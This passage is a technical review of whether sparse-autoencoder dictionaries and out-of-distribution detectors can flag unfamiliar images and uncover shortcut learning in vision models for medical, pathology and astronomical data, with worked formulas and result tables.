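A classifier trained on photographs can recognise a sketch only if the entries it relies on respond to sketches much as they do to photographs. The first four rows are so indirect evidence that many entries keep their meaning. The fall of nearly nine points on artwork suggests that others don't, even though the categories are unchanged. X-rays and tissue slides differ from photographs in both style and content.

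*Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation* (2024) comes closest to covering scientific images. It applies dictionaries for the CLIP backbone to several collections, including the satellite images of EuroSAT. It shows the top images for two dictionary entries in five collections to illustrate that entries generalise, but two examples can't establish how often an entry's name fails to hold in a new domain.

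None of these experiments checks whether names given to entries using photographs still hold on X-rays, tissue or plankton. Whether a name holds may depend on how specific it is. Suppose an entry responds to parallel stripes, and the most striped pictures in its naming set happen to show zebras. The name "zebra" would be wrong on muscle tissue, where "parallel stripes" might still be correct. Photographs alone may not show which name is better, but adding tissue slides to the naming set would rule out "zebra".

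## Whether interpretability tools can flag images a backbone's concepts do not fit

Checking every named dictionary entry against every new collection would take experts too long, so an automatic warning would be useful. Several methods from 2026 use sparse autoencoders that are meant to flag *foreign* images, which come from outside a chosen reference set, and let *familiar* ones through. To justify the extra work, such a method should catch more foreign images than simpler detectors do, or explain its warnings better. Even then, a warning doesn't establish that the backbone's concepts fit an image badly, because they can also fit foreign images well.

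### Distance in feature space

The simplest detector stores the feature vectors of the reference images and measures how far a new image's vector lies from its nearest neighbours among them. It treats all directions in feature space alike, although familiar images may vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along others. The *Mahalanobis distance* d allows for this:

d² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

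Here z is the new image's vector, μ is the average reference vector and Σ is the *covariance matrix*, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together. If the features are uncorrelated, the formula divides each squared deviation by that feature's variance. Suppose one feature has a standard deviation of 10 among familiar images and another has a standard deviation of 1. An image 10 units from average on the first feature scores (10/10)² = 1. An image 5 units from average on the second scores (5/1)² = 25, so it is far more unusual even though it is closer to the average in ordinary distance.

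If the reference set has classes, the usual version computes an average for each class and one covariance matrix Σ shared by all classes, then measures an image's distance to the nearest class average. Researchers typically set the threshold so that 95% of familiar images pass. The *miss rate* is the share of foreign images that also pass.

The Mahalanobis method assumes that the features of each class form a bell-shaped cloud and that all the clouds have the same shape. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, found that the features of several ImageNet networks break this assumption. The feature vectors varied in length much more than it allows, and images with short vectors tended to be scored as familiar whatever they showed. Plain black or single-coloured pictures often produce short vectors, which helps explain why they escape detection. Rescaling every vector to length one improved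 detection consistently across 44 models. Fluorescence microscope images, which are often mostly black, might cause the same problem, but Müller and Hein did not test them.

*MaRS* (Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig, 2026) tests distance detectors on medical images, using frozen features from a small vision transformer trained on photographs. The paper's own method, also called MaRS, trains a small network to compress and rebuild the features of familiar images, then computes the Mahalanobis distance on the part it fails to rebuild. The table gives AUROC multiplied by 100, so random guessing scores 50.

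| Familiar images | Foreign images | Nearest neighbour | Mahalanobis | MaRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells on tumour slides | Cells from unrelated medical tests | >99.9 | >99.9 | >99.9 |
| Cells on tumour slides | Similar slides, other scanners | 90.9 | 92.6 | 93.4 |
| Cells on tumour slides | Other cancers and species | 80.1 | 83.8 | 83.4 |
| Adults' chest X-rays | Children's chest X-rays | 90.6 | 93.1 | 94.0 |
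| Skin lesions without pigment-cell growth | Moles and melanomas | 57.4 | 57.2 | 59.2 |

The detectors flagged images from a new scanner much more reliably than images of a new group of skin lesions. The opposite would be more useful for a diagnostic system, since a good classifier should still work on images from a new scanner but cannot identify a disease that was missing from its training data. The skin result may be partly due to the small reference set, which had 1,535 images of mixed lesion types.

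*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* identifies two reasons for such failures. Sometimes the features don't capture the difference between familiar and foreign images. To estimate how often, the researchers trained a linear classifier on examples of both, which no real detector would have. Even with the largest DINOv2 backbone, its AUROC was more than five points below perfect on one difficult set of foreign photographs. In other cases the features do capture the difference, but unrelated directions dominate the distance. Keeping only the most useful directions raised the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC by more than ten points on average. However, the best directions for one foreign set worked worse on others, and users don't know in advance what kind of foreign image they will get.

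A sparse autoencoder can't solve the first problem, because it only rewrites the features the backbone already computes. It might help with the second by separating useful directions from irrelevant ones.

### SAID, a detector built on dictionary entries

Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, developed a detector called SAID. Their main tests used ImageNet as the reference set and a vision transformer trained to classify it. The method has four steps:

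1. Train a separate sparse autoencoder on each of four layers of the frozen network. Each dictionary has 2,048 entries, of which an image may activate 128 in the two earlier layers and 384 in the two later ones.
2. For each ImageNet class c and layer l, average the dictionary codes of the training images to get a mean code m(c, l). With 1,000 classes and four layers, this gives 4,000 mean codes.
3. For a new image x, let the network predict a class ĉ. At each layer, compute the cosine similarity between the image's code f_l(x) and the mean code of that class.
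4. Average the similarities over the L layers and flag the image if the result is below a threshold τ.

The score is therefore

S(x) = (1/L) Σ_l cos(f_l(x), m(ĉ, l))

If the four similarities are 0.8, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.3, the score is 0.55, and a threshold of 0.6 would flag the image. The separate similarities also show that the image differs from its predicted class mostly in the later layers.

Karmacharya and colleagues tested SAID on eight image collections with unfamiliar subjects. Five contain photographs of objects, living things and textures. The other three contain handwritten digits, clothing and medical images of COVID-19 patients. The table compares SAID with three other methods, including ViM, which combines a distance in feature space with the classifier's outputs.

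| Network | Detector | Average AUROC × 100 | Average miss rate | Miss rate, COVID-19 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | SAID | 92.4 | 26.4% | 7.7% |
| | Mahalanobis | 89.4 | 35.2% | 27.0% |
| | ViM | 89.3 | 36.0% | 10.4% |
| | Nearest neighbour | 87.4 | 37.1% | 31.7% |
| ResNet-50 | SAID | 89.6 | 30.5% | 8.7% |
| | ViM | 89.3 | 29.3% | 4.5% |
| | Nearest neighbour | 87.2 | 34.1% | 4.4% |
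| | Mahalanobis | 74.0 | 57.8% | 39.2% |

SAID led clearly on the vision transformer, but on ResNet-50 it was only 0.3 points ahead of ViM in AUROC and missed slightly more foreign images. Its lead on the transformer also depends on which collections are included. On the five photographic collections, SAID averaged 88.9, against 87.5 for the best rival, a variant of the Mahalanobis detector that also accounts for an image's distance from the reference set as a whole. On ResNet-50, using the classifier's highest raw output did slightly better than SAID on those five, at 84.3 against 84.0.

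Some of SAID's advantage comes from using several layers, which the other methods in the table do not. Textures and digitally corrupted photographs were easiest to detect in earlier layers, while one set of unfamiliar objects and a set of drawings and other artwork were easiest to detect in the last. When Karmacharya and colleagues gave the nearest-neighbour detector features from the same layers, it improved by more than SAID had, although SAID still scored higher.

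*Sparsity as a Key* (Oh, Shin and Kim, 2026) used a dictionary at the last layer only. On the same five photographic collections, its detector averaged 87.3, against 87.2 for the Mahalanobis detector and 87.6 for the variant. Its miss rate, 41.0%, was the lowest of the three, but this is a small gain for training a dictionary.

Oh and colleagues also examined how foreign images get mistaken for familiar ones. For each class, they identified the dictionary entries that activate most strongly on average. When the network classified a foreign nature photograph as a plant pot, the entries typical of plant pots were active, but more weakly than on real plant pots. Entries typical of rosehips, an unrelated class, were almost inactive. An active entry is therefore weak evidence that its name fits the image, and how strongly it activates also matters.

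But their score is mostly unaffected by overall strength, because it compares only proportions. If three typical entries average 6, 3 and 1 for a class, an image with values of 3, 1.5 and 0.5 matches perfectly. SAID's cosine similarity also doesn't change when all the values in a code are halved.

SAID's explanations are also harder to read than the word "sparse" suggests, because each image uses 384 active entries, nearly a fifth of the dictionary. Karmacharya and colleagues found that detection improved as they allowed more active entries, up to about 448, so better detection required longer explanations. A person will look at only the strongest few entries, although the score depends on all of them.

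### Whether the active concepts match the image

SAID's score doesn't use the names of the entries, so Karmacharya and colleagues checked the names separately. They had GPT-5.5, a vision-language model, name the entries from ImageNet photographs. They then took 200 familiar photographs from 40 ImageNet classes, 200 images with unfamiliar subjects, and 200 images of ImageNet subjects in altered form, such as corrupted photographs or artwork.

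For each image, GPT-5.5 judged whether the names of the strongest entries at each layer could apply to it. *Concept agreement* is the share of names that apply. *Layer agreement* is the share of layers in which at least one of the top three names applies. Agreement was higher for familiar images than for either foreign group, and the gap was larger in later layers. Karmacharya and colleagues conclude that a shift is especially visible in high-level concepts, but caution that a mismatch in a late layer may result from differences that arose earlier.

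The growing gap may also reflect how specific the names are. Names in later layers tend to describe more abstract, high-level content. A name like "vibrant yellow and orange colors" can fit both a fish and a stained slide, but "spiders on a spider web" fits little besides that scene.

The judging was also lenient, because GPT-5.5 was told to reject a name only if it clearly did not describe the image. Layer agreement is even more lenient, because only one of three names has to pass. If each wrong name had a 30% chance of passing, independently of the others, at least one of three wrong names would pass 1 − 0.7³ = 66% of the time. Judging randomly chosen names on the same images would show how much agreement arises by chance. The test also provides little evidence about medicine, because only about 25 of the 600 images were medical.

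### Pushing features along a concept

*When Confidence Lacks Concepts* (Chhetri, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) presents CAPS, a method that uses dictionary entries as concepts. CAPS adds the predicted class's typical concepts to an image's features and measures how much the classifier's output changes. The change should be small if the features already contain those concepts.

They first find the 20 dictionary entries that are strongest on average for each class, add up their directions and scale the sum to length one, which gives a class direction v. For a new image with features h, they compute

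h′ = h + βv

where β sets the size of the push. The network then processes h′ in place of h, and the detector flags the image if the score of the predicted class rises by more than a threshold.

The method works because the network rescales the features before it computes class scores. In a simplified example with two features, v = (1, 0) and β = 1. The network scales each vector to length one, and the class score is the first number of the result. An image with h = (3, 1) already points mostly along v, so adding βv raises its score only from 3/√10 = 0.95 to 4/√17 = 0.97, a change of 0.02. An image with h = (1, 3) points mostly in another direction, and its score rises from 1/√10 = 0.32 to 2/√13 = 0.55, a change of 0.24. A threshold of 0.1 would flag only the second image.

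Chhetri and colleagues trained classifiers on some classes of medical images and treated other classes as foreign.

| Images | Foreign classes | AUROC × 100, CAPS | AUROC × 100, Mahalanobis | Miss rate, CAPS | Miss rate, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal OCT | Diabetic swelling, drusen (deposits) | 93.7 | 90.2 | 24.8% | 28.5% |
| Bowel tissue | Tumour and its supporting tissue | 95.3 | 93.5 | 23.2% | 26.4% |
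| Endoscopy | Five classes beyond three healthy landmarks | 79.6 | 84.1 | 55.4% | 40.7% |

CAPS beat the Mahalanobis detector on retinal scans and tissue but did clearly worse on endoscopy. On tissue, another detector came within 0.6 points of CAPS. Chhetri and colleagues attribute the endoscopy result to the small training set of 2,400 images, which may be too few to learn good class directions. Only the retinal network started from ImageNet weights. The other two started from weights learned on endoscopy or pathology images, so these results are limited evidence about photo-trained backbones.

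A clinical expert then examined groups of images that strongly activated the same entry. Each group also included an odd image that barely activated the entry, though the classifier had confidently assigned it to the same class. Without knowing which image was odd, the expert picked it out and identified what the others shared. This supports the interpretation of the chosen entries, but one expert and selected examples aren't enough to tell how often it holds. The shared features that Chhetri and colleagues mention, such as the stomach outlet and traces of bile, all come from endoscopy, where CAPS did worst, so entries can make sense to a clinician without making a good detector.

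### Comparing whole collections

A hospital with a new scanner may care less about any single image than about how the new images differ from the old ones as a group. Flora, Thopalli and colleagues (2026), in *LatentDiff*, compare two collections one dictionary entry at a time. For each entry, they build a histogram of its values in each collection and measure how far the histograms differ. If P and Q are the two histograms and M is their average, the difference is

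JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

where KL is a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another. The result is zero if the histograms are identical and largest if they do not overlap at all. LatentDiff ranks the entries by this difference and reports in which collection each is stronger on average. To name an entry, it finds the words whose vectors lie closest to the entry's direction in the feature space of CLIP, which covers both text and images.

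This procedure can miss differences that no entry captures, so Flora and colleagues added a second branch. It trains a small classifier to tell the collections apart and selects the ten most characteristic images from each. One model writes captions for these images, and another summarises how the captions differ.

LatentDiff was tested on pairs of photo collections that shared a main subject but differed in something rarer. For example, both might show dogs, but only one would include dogs with surfboards. LatentDiff proposed several answers for each pair, and the score was the cosine similarity between the text vectors of the best proposal and the correct answer. The dictionary averaged 0.55, the second branch 0.47 and both together 0.68. VisDiff, an earlier method that captions random samples, averaged 0.30. The scores may understate success. For one pair, the correct answer was "horse"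 and LatentDiff proposed "pasture", which is a real difference but not the labelled one.

All these tests used everyday photographs. Flora and colleagues suggest training dictionaries on medical or satellite images as future work. LatentDiff also can't detect an entry whose meaning changes while its values stay the same. For example, if an entry responds to drains at one hospital and to feeding tubes at another, equally often and equally strongly, its histograms for the two hospitals are identical.

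### How many alarms would be right

A low miss rate doesn't mean that most alarms are right. With the threshold set so that SAID flags 5% of familiar images on the vision transformer, it misses 7.7% of the COVID-19 images. Suppose that 10,000 images arrive and 1% of them are foreign images of this kind:

- Of the 100 foreign images, SAID flags about 92.
- Of the 9,900 familiar images, it flags 495.
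- About 92 of the 587 alarms are therefore right, or 16%.

In general, if π is the share of foreign images, d the share of them that the detector catches and q the share of familiar images it flags, the proportion of alarms that are right is

πd / (πd + (1 − π)q)

With the same π and d, half the alarms would be right if the detector flagged only 0.9% of familiar images. A stricter threshold would achieve that but catch fewer foreign images. The COVID-19 images are also easy to detect, whereas SAID missed 83.8% of the images in the hardest photographic collection. At that rate, only about 16 of 511 alarms would be right.

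Foreign images are much easier to notice when they arrive together. Suppose a laboratory processes 500 images a day, which normally set off about 25 alarms. If a faulty export replaced a whole day's images with others as foreign as the COVID-19 images, the number of alarms would rise to about 460. Detectors like SAID may therefore be more useful for noticing a sudden change than for judging single images.

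### Unfamiliar and unusable images

Even a tool that perfectly detected images unlike a backbone's training data would not show whether the backbone's features work on them. Nearly every medical scan is unlike the photographs DINOv3 learned from, yet DINOv3's frozen features beat a specialised model at finding abnormalities on chest CT. Whether an image is familiar or unfamiliar, the features may or may not be usable for the task.

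| | Features usable | Features unusable |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Slides from a pathology model's reference hospitals | Dogs, for a network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks |
| Unfamiliar | Chest CT, for DINOv3 | Neurons under an electron microscope, for DINOv3 |

Only images in the right-hand column call for action, but a detector of foreign images flags those in the bottom row. It would raise a false alarm about the features on chest CT and miss their failure on the dogs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* gives the dog example. Training had not required the network to tell dogs from cats, so their features overlapped, and the Mahalanobis detector reached an AUROC of only 0.537. The same problem may explain why Di Salvo and colleagues' detectors mostly missed moles and melanomas.

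In *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, Guan and Zhou (2026) found that a model can perform as well on unfamiliar images as on familiar ones. They used a frozen model trained on pathology images and captions to find tumours in lymph-node slides. Images from three hospitals with the same scanner served as the reference, and two other hospitals had different scanners. By Mahalanobis distance, images from one of these two hospitals lay about 130 times as far from the reference as ordinary batches of reference images did, and images from the other lay about 270 times as far. AUROC fell by about 0.25 on the first hospital's images but rose slightly on the second's, even though they were farther from the reference.

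Someone who used distance to decide which hospital to investigate would have picked the wrong one. This shows that greater distance need not mean lower accuracy, though two hospitals are too few to show how the two are related in general. The model's confidence was a better guide, since its predictions at the failing hospital bunched around 50%. But confidence can also mislead, because a classifier may confidently label a dog as a cat.

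Whether features are usable also depends on the task, even within one collection of images. Liu and colleagues tested DINOv3 on 380 endoscopy frames in which experts had outlined five kinds of abnormality. For polyps, the smallest version reached a Dice score of 93.9%, compared with 86.3% for a specialised system. For areas that experts had marked only as suspicious, the scores were 25.3% and 82.6% respectively. A detector that gives each frame a single score can't capture this difference, because the same frame may be usable for one task but not another.

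Two earlier papers also separate harmful shifts from harmless ones. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of how medical AI systems degrade, notes that most research detects shifts without assessing their effect on performance. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) proposes a monitor that tracks disagreement between models instead of distance, so that harmless shifts do not trigger an alert.

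### Tying the score to the task

Distance is more informative when it also depends on the system's answer. In *Foundation Model and Radiomics Distance Scores for Post-Hoc Segmentation Failure Detection*, Joham, Guglielmo and colleagues (2026) tried to detect when a program had outlined the prostate badly on MRI scans. They computed Mahalanobis distances from frozen DINOv3 features, using correctly outlined scans from one hospital as the reference.

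To score a detector, they ranked the scans from least to most suspicious, calculated the average outlining error of the first k scans, and averaged the results over all values of k. They then subtracted the score of a perfect ranking, so zero is ideal and higher scores are worse. They ranked each hospital's scans separately because a detector could otherwise score well just by recognising which hospitals had difficult scans.

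With features of the whole image, the score was 7.3 (in hundredths, where lower is better). Drawing the program's outline on the image didn't help by itself, at 7.7. Using only the features from patches inside the outline cut the score to 4.0, and doing both cut it to 3.0. Joham and colleagues explain that the whole-image features capture how a site looks, not whether the outline is correct. Simple measurements of the outline's shape, which don't require a backbone, did about as well, at 2.8. Two backbones pretrained on medical images had no consistent advantage over DINOv3, so what the features described mattered more than which backbone produced them.

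### What a test of lost meaning would measure

A named entry needs a similar check. The test should ask whether the entry still follows the property in its name, however unusual the images are. One measure is the entry's AUROC for separating images that specialists say show the property from those that do not:

loss of meaning = AUROC_old − AUROC_new

Suppose an entry named "drain" has an AUROC of 0.95 at the old hospital. If a new scanner halves the entry's value on every image, its histogram changes and LatentDiff may rank it near the top. But the order of the images stays the same, so the AUROC is unchanged and the name still fits. If the entry responds to feeding tubes instead at another hospital, its AUROC for drains may fall to about 0.5 even though its histogram hasn't changed.

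The test should also measure whether the output still depends on the entry in the same way. Researchers could set the entry to zero in both collections and compare how the diagnosis changes. Neither measure would reveal a property that the features don't record at all. To look for such a property, researchers would need to train a classifier on labelled images from the new collection and check whether it recognises the property.

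To control for novelty, researchers could test detectors on images equally far from the reference set, only some of which fit the concept names. A distance detector would then score about 0.5, and a detector of lost meaning should do better. The main tests of SAID and CAPS instead measured how well they separate familiar images from foreign ones. Karmacharya and colleagues' concept-agreement test comes closest to this design because it compares names with images. It would be more convincing with specialists as judges, stricter instructions and images matched for distance.

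Such a test needs expert labels from the new collection, so it can't replace an automatic alarm. But a few hundred labelled images, or more for rare findings, could show whether an alarm goes off because features have lost their meaning or only because the scanner is unfamiliar.

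## Whether interpretability tools can find an unknown shortcut

Someone can check whether a dictionary entry still detects chest drains only if they have already thought of drains. A shortcut is *known* if the user can describe the cue before examining the model, and *unknown* otherwise. Users can often test a known shortcut directly, for example by adding the cue to some images and seeing whether the predictions change. Interpretability tools would be most useful for unknown shortcuts, because users don't know which cue to add.

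### Planted cues

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained classifiers to rely on planted cues and tested whether explanations would reveal them. They used hand X-rays sorted by bone age, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. In one version of the hand X-rays, they pasted a hospital tag onto every image of a child before puberty, and in other versions the cue was vertical stripes or a blurred background.

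Each classifier was tested for the shortcut by adding the cue to images it had assigned to other classes and counting how often its prediction switched to the cue's class. The share of switched predictions had to exceed 85% for a shortcut model and stay below 10% for a clean one.

They tested three types of explanation. *Attribution maps* show which pixels most affect the output. *Concept scores*, from a method called TCAV, show how strongly the output depends on a concept the user defines with examples. *Training-example rankings* list the training images that most influenced a prediction.

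When the user knew about the tag or the stripes, attribution maps and concept scores could confirm that the model relied on them. Neither method worked reliably for blur, even when the user knew about it. When the user tested only ordinary medical concepts, the concept scores of shortcut models and clean models were statistically indistinguishable. Attribution maps also gave false positives, highlighting the tag even for clean models that ignored it.

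Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps that the two kinds of model produced for hand X-rays without a tag. For three of the four mapping methods, the average similarity was 0.35 to 0.39, where 1 means identical. They rate this as weak similarity, so the maps did differ. But a difference doesn't show what a model relies on, and a user with only one model has no clean version to compare it with.

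In a separate study, 200 people rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned some of them about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Clean model, no warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Clean model, warning | Shortcut model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
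| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only people who had both a warning and concept scores rejected the shortcut model. Without a warning, maps and concept scores raised some doubt, lowering its rating by a point. However, the ratings are coarse, and people who had a warning but no explanation preferred the shortcut model to the clean one.

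Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues replied the same year, in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), that explanations contain more information about shortcuts than people can see. They first criticised the similarity measures. On the measure for detecting a known cue, a map of pure noise scored 0.965, close to an ideal map's 1.000. This is a serious objection to the measures, but it doesn't affect people's ratings.

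They then replaced the human user with a classifier. For each of three cues (a small square, a stripe and noise over the whole image), they trained 100 networks with the shortcut and 100 without it, on computer-generated pictures of simple shapes. They trained the classifier to tell the two kinds of network apart using explanations from 140 of them, then tested it on explanations from the other 60.

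With attribution maps, accuracy was 72% to 83% on flat shapes and at least 98% on three-dimensional ones. On the three-dimensional shapes, accuracy was almost as high for images that neither contained the cue nor belonged to the class associated with it. With concept-based explanations, accuracy was only 57% to 74%, compared with 50% for guessing.

But the classifier had learned from networks with the same shortcut it was meant to detect, so somebody had to know the cue in advance and train 200 networks. The experiment shows that a shortcut leaves traces in explanations, but not that a detector trained on squares and stripes would recognise noise, which would be closer to finding an unknown shortcut.

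### Searching for candidates

Some newer tools flag possible shortcuts for people to judge. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a ResNet-50 from ImageNet weights to detect melanoma and other skin conditions. For each melanoma image, they calculated how much each internal feature contributed to the prediction, then looked for unusual groups of images with similar contributions. Without anyone having to label rulers first, they found one group of images containing rulers and another with the black circle of a microscope's view. Grouping features instead of images also revealed white hair and a bluish tint, which were not among the artefacts chosen for the experiment.

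Whether grouping reveals a shortcut depends on what one groups. When Pahde and colleagues grouped attribution maps by where they were bright, the black circle stood out because it is always in the same place, but the rulers were scattered among the other images. They also brightened some chest X-rays that showed an enlarged heart. Grouping the maps revealed this change, but grouping the features did not show it clearly. A very common cue may also fail to stand out, as happened with a timestamp they added to endoscopy images.

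An unusual group may reflect a rare but valid sign of disease, so an expert has to inspect it. This can be hard because, as *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes, groups found without patient records may have no clear clinical meaning. Inspection can also miss a cue entirely. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) describes Alzheimer's classifiers that used signs of patients' sex and race that people could not see in the brain scans. Grouping can also miss images on which the model fails. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) argues that a model's features often suppress the irregularities that cause its failures.

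A second approach is to test a very long list of words. Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, started with the 20,000 most common English words and added medical terms. Their method has three steps:

1. A model that matches text with images scores how well each word fits each image.
2. For each word, a linear regression finds the direction v in the tested model's internal features that best predicts those scores.
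3. The method calculates how fast the output S changes, on average, as the features aᵢ of the N images move along v:

ψ = (1/N) Σᵢ ∇S(aᵢ)·v

A large positive or negative ψ suggests that the output depends on the concept. ψ measures the model's response to the concept, so it can differ from a correlation between the concept and the output. Suppose an auditor's hospital puts a marker on most pneumonia X-rays, but the model ignores markers. The marker will still correlate with the model's predictions, even though removing it would not change them.

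Janizek and colleagues tested their auditing method on images of simple coloured shapes. They trained models on images where a cue made one label less likely, then audited them on images where the cue made that label more likely. The method got the direction of the cue's effect right in 92% of 60 trials, against 18% for a method based on correlation alone. In separate tests, it failed for cues defined by position, such as left or right. The method can find a cue nobody suspected, but only if there is a word for the cue and the text-image model recognises it, and faint scanner noise may meet neither condition.

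A related method works on linear probes, provided that the backbone has a matching text encoder. Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings*, set each class's initial weights to the text vector of its name and then trained the probe. If the trained weights w_k for class k have moved towards an unrelated concept c, the probe may have learned a shortcut. With M(c) as the text vector of c, the score is

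s = w_k·M(c) − min over k′ of w_k′·M(c)

so it is high when c resembles the weights of class k much more than those of some other class. For the ImageNet class "fire truck", the method found firemen. The researchers then generated pictures of peafowl. The classifier recognised all of them when the peafowl was alone but only 5.3% when there were firemen too, and it called 93.4% of the second group fire trucks.

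This method needs no images in which the shortcut fails, which is useful because a hospital's archive may not contain any. But its list of concepts comes from captions of the training images, generated by a model trained on everyday scenes. These captions are unlikely to mention a scanner's noise pattern or a subtle change in stain.

*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes an AI agent that guesses what a model relies on, tests the guess and revises it. On 130 object-recognition models with 18 types of planted dependence, the agent did better than versions that did not review their own conclusions.

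### Entries that differ between scanners

Users may know where a shortcut could come from without knowing what it looks like. For instance, a laboratory has records of which scanner produced each slide, even if nobody can describe how the scanners' images differ. *EXPOSE* (Witte, Lennartz and colleagues, 2026) used such records to remove scanner information from a pathology backbone's features.

The researchers wanted to predict from small tissue samples whether prostate cancer would return within five years of surgery. They had 8,141 samples with matching images from two scanners, A and B. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 3,840 entries on both sets of images, then trained a linear classifier to tell A from B using the entries' average values. The entries with the largest positive weights were the best evidence for scanner B, so they set those to zero. They trained the relapse predictor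 on images from scanner A only and tested it on both scanners and on four unseen conditions, including thinner and thicker tissue sections.

The table gives AUROC multiplied by 100.

| Features | Scanners A and B | Four unseen conditions | Thin sections only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original backbone features | 68.39 | 61.42 | 60.48 |
| All dictionary entries | 69.32 | 60.87 | 57.78 |
| 256 entries masked | 69.57 | 61.03 | 57.80 |
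| 3,500 entries masked | 69.18 | 62.16 | 58.63 |

With 3,500 dictionary entries masked, the average score on unseen conditions was about 0.7 points higher than with the original features, but the score on thin sections was nearly two points lower. The loss came from replacing the original features with dictionary entries, which lowered the thin-section score by 2.7 points. Masking then raised it by less than one point.

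The number of masked entries is also hard to choose in advance. A user with images from only scanners A and B would have picked 256, which gave the best score on those scanners but did worse than the original features on the unseen conditions.

Removing scanner information is also unlikely to have caused the gain. The researchers started by masking the entries that pointed to scanner B, so the 340 that remained should be those that point most strongly to scanner A. The predictor may have overfitted less because it had so few inputs. Masking 3,500 random entries would test this, but the main relapse results include no such control.

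EXPOSE can find differences that nobody has described, but only between groups of images that somebody has already labelled. It needs scanner labels, just as tests for medical-centre signatures need centre labels. The entries it found also did not make the cue obvious. The strongest scanner entries often responded to similar tissue in images from both scanners, although some also responded to the background.

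### A detection map that overrode the pixels

The clearest discovery of a shortcut in a recent scientific model came from editing the model's inputs. AION-1 is an astronomical model trained on data about more than 200 million objects, including images, spectra and catalogue measurements. One of its inputs is a *detection map*, in which a survey's software marks the pixels that belong to each object it has found. Kendiukhov (2026) showed in *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* that AION-1 relies on this map more than on the image.

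Kendiukhov moved the marked region in the map by 25 pixels without changing the image. The model's estimate of a galaxy's brightness typically changed by 79%, although the image still contained all the galaxy's light. Its estimates of size, shape and redshift changed too. As a control, Kendiukhov changed the galaxy's recorded position in the sky, which should not affect the estimates. Editing the map had 110 to 4,400 times as much effect.

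Shrinking the region marked on the map by five pixels made the model's brightness estimate collapse, but enlarging it by ten barely changed the estimate. Where two galaxies overlapped, marking the neighbour as well added its light to the marked region but left the estimate almost unchanged. The estimate therefore seems to depend mainly on whether the map shows an object at the centre. It isn't a sum of the light inside the marked region.

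This matters because the survey's software mistakenly marked nothing at the target's position in 3.68% of 5,000 real images. Cosmologists group galaxies by *redshift*, the stretching of a galaxy's light as the universe expands, which indicates how far away it is. They need an accurate average redshift for each group. In each of 40 runs, Kendiukhov gave maps from real failures to a different 3.68% of the galaxies. The error in the worst group's average was typically 0.71 times the limit set for the LSST sky survey, but it exceeded the limit in 12 runs. Adding errors in the marked positions raised this error to 8.3 times the limit, which Kendiukhov treats as an upper bound.

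The size of the effect depends on how realistic the edits are. Completely blank maps would have produced errors of up to 2.7 times the limit, but none of the 184 real failures had a blank map. The remedy was to leave out the map, which made the model's redshift estimates from images slightly more accurate and kept its brightness estimates about as accurate as before. Replacing the real map with a standard disc made both clearly worse.

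AION-1 receives the detection map separately from the image, so researchers could test for a shortcut by editing each input in turn, without suspecting any of them beforehand. In an X-ray, the scanner's effect is mixed into the same pixels as the anatomy, so researchers can't change it alone unless they already know what it looks like.

Kendiukhov also tested whether sparse autoencoders could control the effect of the map. Each test added a direction to the model's internal features when the map was in the wrong place, to see how much of the lost brightness estimate came back:

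recovery = (estimate after adding the direction − estimate with the wrong map) / (estimate with the right map − estimate with the wrong map)

A random direction recovered 13.4%. The difference between the average features with correct and wrong maps recovered 64.3%. Kendiukhov then trained 15 dictionaries and, from each, built a direction using the entries that responded most to a correct map. These directions recovered between 26.0% and 74.7%, and 13 of the 15 recovered less than the difference of averages. Changing only the random seed moved the result by up to 18 points.

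The dictionaries that reconstructed the features best were not necessarily the most useful. The one with the lowest reconstruction error left 2.3% of the features' variance unexplained and recovered 53.5%, while the one that recovered the most left 6.7% unexplained. A dictionary reconstructs features well by capturing whatever varies most in them, which may not be what controls the output. AION-1 is only one model, and its input is unusual, but the result is a reason not to choose a dictionary for intervention by its reconstruction error.

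### Editing a medical model's concepts

Some medical models are built so that experts can correct them. A *concept bottleneck* model first scores a list of named concepts, then computes its diagnosis from those scores alone. If the last step is linear, an expert can predict how editing one concept score will change the diagnosis score, because the change equals the size of the edit times that concept's weight.

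*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 study of arthritis in knee X-rays by Koh and colleagues. The model's performance improved significantly when experts edited its concept predictions. One would expect this if wrong concept scores had caused many of the errors.

Thapa, Quest and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, added a concept layer to an existing model for ovarian ultrasound at the Mayo Clinic. They worked with clinicians to choose 34 concepts, such as fluid in the abdomen and solid parts within a mass. When the model was wrong, an algorithm changed the most influential concept scores until the diagnosis became correct, and experts reviewed the changes. The researchers then retrained the final layer on the corrected examples. On 644 images from outside the original data, accuracy rose from 74.0% to 75.3%, a gain of about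 eight images. On familiar images it stayed at 85.0%, below the original model's 89.0%.

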